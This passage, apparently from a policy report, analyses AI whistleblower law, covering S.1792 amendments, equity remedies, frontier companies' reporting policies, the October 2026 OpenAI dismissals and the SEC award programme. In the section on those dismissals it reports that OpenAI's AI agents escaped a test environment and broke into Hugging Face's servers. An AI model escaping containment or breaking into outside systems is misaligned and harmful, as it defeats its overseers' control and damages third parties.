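Gitau and colleagues argue that a remedy covering 20 to 30% of the economic harm is inadequate. That range seems too low for an employee who loses only future pay, but plausible for one who also loses vested shares. If the company also cancelled the illustrative employee's $2 million holding, the total loss would be $3.12 million before subtracting any new earnings. Awarding double the cash pay would cover about 36% of that loss, and awarding it once would cover 18%.

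If the company instead leaves the vested shares alone but keeps the employee out of a share sale, back pay doesn't help, because the employee still owns the shares and has lost no wages. In the earlier example of a missed sale, the employee ended up $500,000 worse off than a colleague when the price halved. They could claim that sum as compensatory damages, or ask the court to order a buyout as another "appropriate remedy", but S.1792 guarantees neither, and naming equity in the back-pay clause would not change that.

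### The July 2026 amendments

The amendments by Gitau and colleagues, from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), would define back pay to include "equity or equity-like compensation". This change is worth $1.12 million to the illustrative employee, whether or not they have other earnings. They would also no longer have to predict how a judge will treat their grants before deciding whether to speak.

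They would also presume retaliation if the company punished someone within ninety days of a report, unless it could prove otherwise. Another California law, SB 497, has a similar rule. The tester who reported on March 1 and lost their job on April 15 would benefit. But private companies may hold share sales only once a year, so a whistleblower's exclusion from a sale would often fall outside the ninety days. For equity, the presumption should also cover the first share sale after the report, whenever it happens.

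Injunctions would let a court stop retaliation while the case continues. The airline procedure in S.1792 already allows the Labor Department to order provisional reinstatement, though federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders. The amendment borrows a California rule under which a labour official asks a court to intervene after finding reasonable cause to suspect a violation. An agency might not reach that finding within the twenty business days a tender offer must stay open, so Ganz and Koch's proposal to let the whistleblower ask the court directly would suit share sales better.

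Finally, the amendments would allow fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, about twenty-two times the largest award in the table. SB 53 leaves California's existing fine for retaliation at up to $10,000. The amendments would also let prosecutors seek prison sentences for managers who deliberately retaliate. The maximum sentence would be five years if the report concerned a serious public danger.

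To deal with vested shares and the problem of price, a legislator could add terms like these:

1. Retaliation includes cancelling, reducing or buying back equity, delaying its vesting, or limiting a person's part in any sale that the employer arranges or approves.
2. For equity that would have vested, the employer must deliver the shares and also pay their value on the vesting date in cash.
3. A person wrongly kept out of a sale may require the employer to buy the shares they would have sold, at the price in that sale.

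Delivering the shares would put the employee in roughly the same position as colleagues who kept theirs, and the court would need to value the shares only to calculate the cash half of the award. The buyout would give the employee in the example up to $2 million for shares that neither back-pay calculation covers.

### The case for a narrower law

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a competitor could obtain model weights or technical methods by hiring someone who had access to them. S.1792 largely avoids this because it protects only reports made to officials or within the company. The Institute suggests that Congress could limit protection further, to reports made to one secure government office. That would keep secrets safer, but someone who first told a manager would lose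 protection.

S.1792 may protect trade secrets so strongly that it leaves some whistleblowers unprotected. It covers only "lawful" acts of providing information, and the existing immunity for sharing trade secrets with officials applies only to reports of suspected violations of law. If a tester gave an agency confidential results about a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and so not protected. Congress should extend the immunity to confidential reports of the dangers that the bill covers.

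Cost is a weaker objection. Bullock and Arnold note that S.1792 imposes no testing, paperwork or limits on releases, and that companies can comply by not retaliating. But the bill applies to employers throughout the economy, and even a company that did nothing wrong would have to pay lawyers to defend a claim. SB 53 applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A federal law could use a similar threshold for its largest fines while protecting workers at every employer. Under the airline procedure, the Labor Department can order someone who files a frivolous complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, which is too little to discourage a determined complainant.

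SB 53's threshold is hard to apply because a tester can't calculate whether a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths. Some critics may still prefer it to a test as vague as "substantial and specific danger". But under that test, a court could ask whether a competent tester would have considered the danger serious, and decades of cases about federal employees would give it some guidance.

The ninety-day presumption creates a more practical problem. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect reports made as part of someone's job, and a safety researcher may report hazards every week. Under both rules, a company could almost never dismiss a safety researcher, even for poor work, without facing a presumption of retaliation. It might respond by hiring fewer safety researchers or moving the work to outside firms that the law doesn't cover. A legislator could limit the presumption to written reports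 that the employee identifies as a safety concern, and apply the ordinary burden of proof to routine test results.

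## Checking a company's whistleblower policy

Most people who see a danger at work tell someone inside the company before they go to a regulator. Three quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had first tried to raise the matter internally, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that asks AI companies to publish their whistleblower policies. At that stage the company's own rules matter most. A company can promise to protect reports that no statute covers, but it also writes the promise, interprets it and decides whether to keep it.

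### What to look for

A reader should start by collecting the employment, confidentiality and equity agreements as well as the policy, because any of them may contradict it. These questions will find most of the gaps:

1. Who is covered? Look in the definitions for former employees, contractors and outside testers.
2. Which concerns count? They should include dangers that break no law.
3. Who receives a report? It should not be the person whose decision is in question, or a lawyer whose job is to defend the company.
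4. Is anonymity real? Check who runs the hotline, what it records, and whether the reporter can answer follow-up questions without giving a name.
5. Do directors see reports? "Will" is a commitment, while "may" and "as appropriate" leave the choice to managers.
6. Which outside disclosures are allowed? Regulators, outside evaluators and journalists each need a separate answer.
7. Does the ban on retaliation name equity? It should cover vested shares, unvested grants and access to share sales, and it should include a remedy.
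8. Does the company publish outcomes, such as how many reports it received and what happened to the people who made them?
9. Can the company change the policy whenever it likes, and can an employee enforce it?

It also helps to test the policy on a specific case, such as the biological weapons example, to see where a report would go and what anyone would have to do about it.

### OpenAI's policy

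In October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblower policy. That version was three pages long, and OpenAI's (2026) revision, dated January 12, is thirteen. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates the revision the most comprehensive policy from any frontier company.

OpenAI's policy lets staff, contractors and interns report any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers or society, including concerns about weak safeguards, even if no one has broken a law. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous can use a hotline that allows two-way messages, and OpenAI says it cannot access data that would identify the sender.

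The biological weapons tester would therefore have no trouble making a report. OpenAI's Compliance team would then consult experts and determine whether the right people had made the release decision with enough information. If they had, the review could end there. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. The company could follow the policy exactly, confirm that senior managers knew about the test result, and release the model anyway.

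OpenAI has some reason for this design, since safety decisions involve real disagreement and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule the people who made them. But that is also a reason to send serious disagreements to the board, and the policy leaves this to Compliance, which may inform the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". The policy also gives whistleblowers no way to appeal the outcome.

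AIWI praises OpenAI for promising to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within thirty. However, the policy applies those deadlines to reports of misconduct. OpenAI promises people who raise safety concerns only a message when the review is over. AIWI judged that OpenAI had wholly or partly adopted eight of its thirteen recommendations, but found no commitment to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires.

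OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers "any adverse action" against someone who raised a concern, which is broad enough to include cancelling an equity grant or excluding someone from a tender offer. But the policy's examples are dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and harassment, and it never mentions equity. It covers former employees only in its appendix for the European Union. Elsewhere, the policy might no longer cover someone who reports a danger, resigns and is then left out of a tender offer.

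### The other four companies

Anthropic published a whistleblower policy in December 2025, but it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety commitments. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other complaints fall under unpublished policies. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider, and the policy also seems to cover research partners. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer, so the executive in charge of meeting the commitments would normally receive claims that the company has broken them.

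AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first company to publish its whistleblower policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. This is slightly generous, because SB 53 took effect within weeks of that. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of how well the policy works, which no other frontier company had done.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published a full policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Google points to its general code of conduct, which is public, and to internal policies, which are not. xAI gave a short reason for keeping its policy private, recorded by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety: the policy applies only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, since job applicants have an obvious interest in it too. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered questions about publication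 from Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

The best information about the unpublished policies comes from the companies' own answers to a questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which has no answers from Meta. The table combines the published policy texts with these answers, which outsiders cannot check and which are marked "own answer".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
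|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2024, revised January 2026 | December 2025, for breaches of its safety framework | Code of conduct only | No | No |
| Former employees | EU only | Covered (own answer) | Covered (own answer) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dangers that break no law | Covered | Covered (own answer) | Covered (own answer) | Not covered (own answer) | Unknown |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, through an outside provider | Yes, with technical safeguards (own answer) | Yes, but no safeguards specified (own answer) | Unknown |
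| Board | Told at managers' discretion | Unclear | Unclear | Not listed as a recipient (own answer) | Unknown |
| Retaliation named | Dismissal, demotion and harassment, but not equity | Unclear | Seven types, including cuts in pay or benefits (own answer) | None (own answer) | Unknown |
| Outcomes published | No | No | No | No | No |

Google DeepMind's answers are the strongest in some respects. It said it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives a final outcome within ninety days, and lets whistleblowers go to regulators if it misses a deadline. But AIWI notes that an evaluation of whistleblower systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands ranked Google in the bottom three. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without seeing the company's internal policies.

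None of the four companies reported in the questionnaire that their policies set out concrete remedies for victims of retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement. Three reported that they discipline people who retaliate, which may deter retaliation but does not restore a lost equity grant.

### How they compare with the right-to-warn letter

The right-to-warn letter's four demands concerned agreements and equity, anonymous reporting, open criticism and public disclosure.

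Anthropic comes closest on agreements, having said that none of its own contain clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI still has confidentiality clauses that can limit public disclosure, and keeps non-disparagement terms where both sides have agreed to them. Google DeepMind also reported clauses that limit public disclosure. None of the published texts or answers guarantees access to share sales.

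OpenAI and Anthropic offer anonymous channels, but the reports go to company executives. OpenAI's policy also links to the California Attorney General's hotline, so staff can approach a regulator. This does not meet the letter's demand for a route to an independent organisation with AI expertise. In its questionnaire answers, OpenAI listed an "external/independent third party" among the recipients of reports, but it may have meant the firm that hosts its hotline, which passes reports on without assessing them.

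Public disclosure is harder to assess. Asked about disclosure to outsiders such as journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all ticked a box for "full" protection. Taken literally, that would come close to the letter's most disputed demand. But OpenAI added a note citing only government agencies, and its published policy protects disclosure to the press only where European law does. The same answer from Anthropic and Google DeepMind warrants caution until they publish the wording of their policies. xAI said more plainly that it protects only reports to a competent authority.

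### The campaign for publication and the views of insiders

AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and academics. At the time, OpenAI was the only frontier company that had published its policy, according to a press release from Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German charity that hosts AIWI. The campaign grades companies on transparency rather than the quality of their policies. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its policy and Level 2 by publishing evidence of how well its system works. No frontier company has reached Level 2.

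Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's revision followed within six months, though OpenAI told AIWI it had already begun its revision. Another company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, but AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not tell Transformer which one.

AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One former insider said managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training. Another person expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. These are only individual accounts, but they suggest a policy needs to cover less obvious forms of punishment, such as a smaller equity grant the following year.

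Better evidence may come from a survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks about barriers to speaking up, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Respondents need not name their employer, so AIWI screens out impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer. People with a grievance may be keener to take part, and the most frightened may stay away, so the results would not give a reliable rate of retaliation.

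*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers polled by Movchan, a marketing agency, had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting. These concerns included capability and accuracy as well as safety, and the "AI workers" may include many people who have never worked at a frontier company, so the numbers are too uncertain to use as an estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, fear of losing equity was almost as common as fear of blacklisting, and a company can easily address equity in its policy.

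### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI's policy was less than nine months old when the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals became public on October 1, 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the company's own investigation.

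OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Bloomberg reported that at least some of this information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a further statement, it denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

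The researchers published a four-page letter on October 8. They denied leaking to the press and wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
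- Wang said that the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she said, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni reported being told that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety organisations. The letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

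These accounts fit more than one explanation. OpenAI may have found real breaches that it cannot describe without revealing more confidential information, or it may have applied its rules strictly to people whose outside contacts had become inconvenient. Koch and two co-authors take the second view in a commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). They point out that OpenAI had signed a White House accord on working with outside evaluators two days earlier. The timing alone proves little, and Koch runs a group that campaigns for whistleblowers.

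Judged by the checklist, the policy offered the three researchers little protection in either case. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and improper system access as misconduct, and METR is not an outside authority to which staff are free to report. In his defence, Korbak says OpenAI had authorised his contact with METR. The policy does not explain how staff can tell what is authorised, require written reasons for a dismissal or provide an independent review.

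The law probably offers them little more. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, pointed out that California law generally does not protect disclosures to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside safety group, and thought there probably should not be one. He withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right. Korbak's best defence also weakens any whistleblower claim, because OpenAI could reply that he was only doing his job.

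Neither OpenAI nor the researchers appear to have said publicly what happened to their equity. Their unvested grants have probably lapsed, but if OpenAI has kept its 2024 promise, they still own whatever had vested.

An earlier dismissal is just as hard to judge. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT and had raised child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Sayidali and colleagues stress that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections and that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. But a company must also be able to dismiss someone for discrimination even if they have recently raised a concern. Only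 someone with access to the evidence and no stake in the outcome could settle the matter.

### The companies' case for limits on disclosure

AI companies have good reasons to restrict what staff tell outsiders, even outsiders who work on safety. Details of a company's infrastructure could help someone steal its models. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) favour outside reviews, but in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* they cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services identified a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach data belonging to the bank Capital One.

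They recommend that companies vet reviewers, record which files the reviewers open, and appoint an internal contact. These measures don't work if each employee decides independently what to send. OpenAI also has a point that people who handle dangerous systems must be able to trust one another.

This supports a rule on outside disclosure, but the company needs to make the rule clear before anyone breaks it. It could list approved evaluators and the kinds of information staff may share with them, and name a person who must answer requests in writing within a few days. Staff who keep to those limits should be safe from discipline. A warning could be the normal response to an honest mistake that exposes nothing dangerous. With such a rule, OpenAI and Korbak could have settled most of their disagreement by looking at the list.

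### Whether a voluntary policy binds the company

A company can usually amend its policy. OpenAI replaced its 2024 policy with a better one in 2026, and could later weaken it. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer could end a job-security policy that had no fixed duration, as long as it waited a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice and left vested benefits alone.

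Suing on a policy is also difficult. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any lawful reason. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. The California Supreme Court was slightly more generous in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), accepting that written personnel policies can help create an implied contract. But it noted that most courts will not let an implied contract override an at-will clause the employee has signed. A dismissed whistleblower would normally do better to rely on a statute, if one applies. The policy could still help show that the company departed from its own procedures.

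A company could easily strengthen the promise in its whistleblower policy. Its employment and equity agreements could include the policy as a term, state that the policy overrides the at-will clause, and bar the company from weakening it for anyone who has already made a report. A company that means to keep its promise loses little by doing this. If a company refuses, staff should treat the policy as a statement of intentions and get legal advice before relying on it.

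Even an enforceable promise is of limited use if nobody notices when the company breaks it. Colleagues are often the first to suspect a breach, and they have some power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how scarce, highly paid researchers have pushed OpenAI and other companies to change course. That pressure helps when a dismissal becomes public, but colleagues may never know that someone received a smaller grant or was left out of a share sale.

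Published figures could reveal a pattern that is hard to see in individual cases. AIWI suggests that companies report how many complaints they receive, how many are anonymous and what share of the people who made them later leave. Suppose 15% of a company's staff normally leave each year, but four of the ten people who reported concerns in one year leave within the next twelve months. At the normal rate, four or more of the ten would leave only about one time in twenty. Directors would have a good reason to investigate, although the figures would not prove retaliation, since people who report a danger may already be unhappy. The company should also count how many of the people who reported concerns lost grants or missed a share sale.

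An AI company that receives few or no safety reports may have a hotline that employees don't trust. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The study found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines.

When a company receives only a handful of reports a year, detailed figures could identify the people who made the reports. An outside reviewer who reads the files and interviews staff in confidence could avoid this problem. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers things they have not told senior management, though others may censor themselves. The reviewer should be able to compare each whistleblower's pay, grants and access to share sales with those of similar colleagues, and should report to the directors without going through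 the managers who made those decisions.

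## How the SEC pays whistleblowers

A good policy or statute keeps whistleblowers from losing money by reporting, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can make them rich. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it pays people whose information leads to a successful case. It had awarded more than $2.2 billion by September 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The programme covers only violations of securities law, which protects investors rather than the general public, so most AI dangers fall outside it. Some AI employees could still use it today, and its record gives bounty designers an idea of what to expect.

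### From a tip to a payment

A whistleblower sends the SEC a tip online or on paper and declares, under penalty of perjury, that it is true as far as they know. Someone who wants to stay anonymous must file through a lawyer, who checks their identity and keeps a signed copy of the form. The SEC might not learn the person's name until it is about to pay them.

The whistleblower must provide the information voluntarily, before the SEC or certain other authorities ask them about the subject. The information must also be original, which means that the whistleblower knows it first-hand or worked it out through their own analysis, and that the SEC does not already have it from someone else. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme, then took the same information to the SEC when its investigation was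 well under way. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's decision to pay him nothing. An AI employee who talks to the press before going to the SEC also risks being denied an award.

If the SEC investigates and wins sanctions of more than $1 million, it posts a notice on its website. The whistleblower then has ninety days to claim an award, and can lose the entire award by missing the notice. SEC staff make a preliminary decision, which the claimant can contest before the commissioners make the final one. The process commonly takes several years.

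The award is 10 to 30% of the money the SEC collects, which may be much less than the company was ordered to pay. If a company pays a $20 million order in full, the whistleblower receives between $2 million and $6 million. If it goes bankrupt after paying $5 million, the range is $500,000 to $1.5 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved staff a great deal of time. They won an award but received no payment, because the SEC had not yet collected anything.

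The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which Congress set up for this purpose and which held about $319 million in September 2025. The fund's money comes from sanctions paid by violators of securities law, so neither taxpayers nor the defrauded investors pay for the awards.

### What raises or lowers the percentage

The SEC presumes that it should pay the full 30% if that comes to $5 million or less, which covers cases in which it collects up to about $16.7 million. The presumption does not apply to whistleblowers who took part in the misconduct, unreasonably delayed reporting it or interfered with their company's internal reporting system. The SEC can also set the presumption aside if the whistleblower gave only limited help.

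In larger cases, the percentage depends mainly on how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It can also rise if the violation was still harming investors or if the whistleblower used the company's internal reporting system. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for delays in reporting and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

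Both reductions could affect AI employees who hold equity. Suppose an employee learns in January that the company has misled investors about safety, but waits until after a tender offer in July to report it. The SEC might reduce the award for the six-month delay. If the employee sold shares in the tender offer at a price supported by the deception, the SEC could also say that they profited from the misconduct. It might also treat the sale as a separate violation.

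### Compliance staff and the 120-day rule

The SEC generally does not pay employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, or outside accountants who discover a violation while auditing the company. It also excludes most directors and officers who heard about the violation from someone else. Companies rely on these people to find problems and get them fixed, and a bounty could tempt them to go straight to the SEC. They can still qualify if they reasonably believe a report is needed to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or if the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also qualify 120 days after telling a supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer.

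It is unclear how the SEC would apply this to AI safety staff. A researcher who tests models probably isn't a compliance employee, but someone who checks whether each release follows the company's published safety framework might be. That person would be wise to report to a supervisor in writing and keep a dated copy.

A different 120-day rule protects people who report internally first. If they go to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats their information as though they had submitted it on the day of the internal report. Suppose the biological weapons tester tells the board on March 1 that the company has given investors a false account of the test, and a colleague sends the same information to the SEC on April 10. The tester still counts as first if they file by June 29. If the company investigates the internal report and then reports what it finds to the SEC, a tester who files in time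 also gets credit for everything the company discloses.

The rule preserves the tester's claim to an award but does not protect them from retaliation. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation, which provides double back pay, covers only people who have already reported to the SEC. If the tester had told only the board when the company dismissed them on April 15, they could still win an award by filing with the SEC by June 29, but they could not sue over the dismissal under Dodd-Frank. Filing with the SEC on the same day as the internal report avoids the problem.

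### The record since 2023

The SEC's fiscal year ends on September 30. The 2023 figures come from Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site, and the 2026 figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The rest come from the SEC's own reports.

| Fiscal year | People given awards | Total awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
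| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

Averages are a poor guide to what a typical whistleblower receives, because a few huge awards make up much of the total. One person received $279 million in 2023, and two people shared about $98 million in 2024. By August 2026, three people had received nearly 90% of the money awarded in fiscal 2026, while fourteen had received less than $500,000 each, according to a count by Whistleblower Network News.

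Lawyers for whistleblowers give several reasons for the fall in 2025. Outten & Golden (2026) points to a 17% cut in the SEC's staff and to new enforcement priorities. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, blames small awards and "overly technical denials". The SEC rejected claims from 275 people in fiscal 2025, more than five times as many as it rewarded. It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Smoak also thinks the SEC has become stingier, though it still seems to support the programme strongly.

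The number of people paid hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the total fell because awards were smaller. The SEC may not have lowered the percentages it pays. It presumes that awards of up to $5 million should be set at 30% of the money collected, so a small award usually suggests that it collected little or divided the award among several people. If the SEC had become less generous, the change would be more likely to show up in denials or in the largest cases. This is hard to check because the SEC seldom publishes the percentage it paid.

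The SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times the new awards it granted that year, because it was still paying awards it had granted earlier.

Awards may remain low for some years. In fiscal 2026, the SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions and obtained about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Awards from those actions would total between $110 million and $330 million if the SEC collected every dollar and owed an award in every case. The actual total will be much lower because many cases involve no whistleblower.

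The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and 27,000 in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. Most of the awards made in 2025 were for tips sent years earlier, and the tips from 2025 may not lead to awards until the 2030s. Dividing the 2025 tips by that year's 48 awards, which gives one award for about every 560 tips, is therefore a poor measure of a tip's chance of success. The totals are also inflated, because the same two individuals sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without them, tips rose by more than a third, from just under 11,000 to about 15,000. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and did so to five people in fiscal 2025, but this does little to stop someone who sends thousands of tips without claiming an award.

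### Agreements that impede reporting

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The ban covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Without this rule, a company could defeat the programme by making employees promise not to use it.

The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid a $130,000 fine over a form that threatened staff with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without permission from the company's lawyers. The SEC knew of nobody the form had kept from reporting. The form predated the Dodd-Frank Act, and KBR agreed to change it.

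Later penalties have been larger. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023, partly because it gave departing employees their deferred pay only if they stated that they had filed no complaints with any government agency. J.P. Morgan's brokerage business paid $18 million in January 2024 over settlements that restricted what its clients could tell the SEC. In January 2025, the hedge fund Two Sigma paid $90 million in a case that was mainly about its failure to fix weaknesses in its trading models but also covered its separation agreements.

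The SEC also objects to agreements that allow people to report but make them give up any award. In September 2024, it fined seven listed companies a total of more than $3 million for such terms. The rule also applies to private companies, as Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) points out. Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements required employees to waive awards.

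Reporting a violation of the rule can itself lead to an award. Someone who sent the SEC an illegal exit agreement that led to an $18 million fine could receive between $1.8 million and $5.4 million. But most of these fines are too small to qualify, because awards require a fine of more than $1 million. Only one of the seven companies fined in September 2024 paid more than that.

### The complaint about OpenAI

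In June 2024, a few weeks after Kelsey Piper's story about OpenAI's exit terms, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements were illegal. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up with a letter to the SEC's chair on July 1. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public on July 13.

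KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, lists four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret the agreements that contained these violations.
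- Employees had to give up whistleblower awards.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

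The exit release that Vox published made an exception for government agencies, so the allegation about consent must rest on other documents, such as employment agreements. The allegation about awards has more support, because employees who signed the release waived money from agency proceedings. OpenAI could argue that the waiver didn't affect SEC awards, since they come from a government fund. But a departing employee with a week to sign would probably not have noticed that distinction, and might have concluded that reporting could never earn them money.

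Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman on August 1 and requested answers within two weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked for permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Many such requests would have supported the allegation about consent, but a lack of requests would not have cleared the company, since employees who expect a refusal may never ask.

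Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC does not appear to have announced a penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. That doesn't show the agreements were lawful, because the SEC investigates in private and can close a case without explanation. The complaint's clearest effect may have been political, since Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following May.

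### When an AI employee could claim an award

The ban on securities fraud applies to private companies as well as listed ones. An AI company that sells shares to investors may not make false or misleading statements about anything a reasonable investor would consider important, which can include safety. The SEC has already punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 in fines, though neither fine would have been large enough for a whistleblower award.

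Suppose a private AI company raises $5 billion and tells investors that every model it has released passed its tests for biological weapons risk. A tester knows that the latest model failed and that managers released it anyway. The tester sends the SEC the test results, the date managers saw them, and the statement to investors. The company eventually pays a $40 million penalty.

The tester's award would be between $4 million and $12 million. At 20%, it would be $8 million, and after paying a lawyer a third, the tester would keep about $5.3 million before tax. That is more than twice the value of the illustrative employee's vested shares, but the tester would probably wait years for it and might receive nothing. The company could argue that investors didn't care about the test, or that its executives had made an honest mistake. The tester would also need to know what the company had told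 investors, and the safety team seldom sees private fundraising documents.

A fraud case also usually requires a specific claim by the company. A statement that every model passed a particular test is either true or false, but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to support most cases.

Now suppose the company tells investors that its latest model failed the test, that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that it has released the model anyway. The danger to the public is the same, but nobody has misled investors. If the release breaks no other law, the SEC has nothing to penalise and cannot pay the tester. Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation probably wouldn't protect the tester either, because they could not reasonably believe the company had violated securities law.

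Even when the SEC can pay a whistleblower, the size of the award depends on the penalty, not on how many people were in danger. Someone who reports a misleading statement about revenue could earn far more than someone who reports a misleading statement about a biological weapons test.

### What changes after a public listing

A listed company has to publish a prospectus, annual and quarterly reports, and notices of certain important events. Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, its safety staff have been able to compare what they know with what the company tells the public. They can now notice a false statement without seeing confidential fundraising documents.

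Listed companies also have to describe the main risks to their business, and they can break the law by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019, Facebook paid the SEC $100 million for telling investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that someone had. An AI company might do much the same if it warned that its models "could" help an attacker after learning that one already had. An award based on a $100 million penalty would be $10 million to $30 million.

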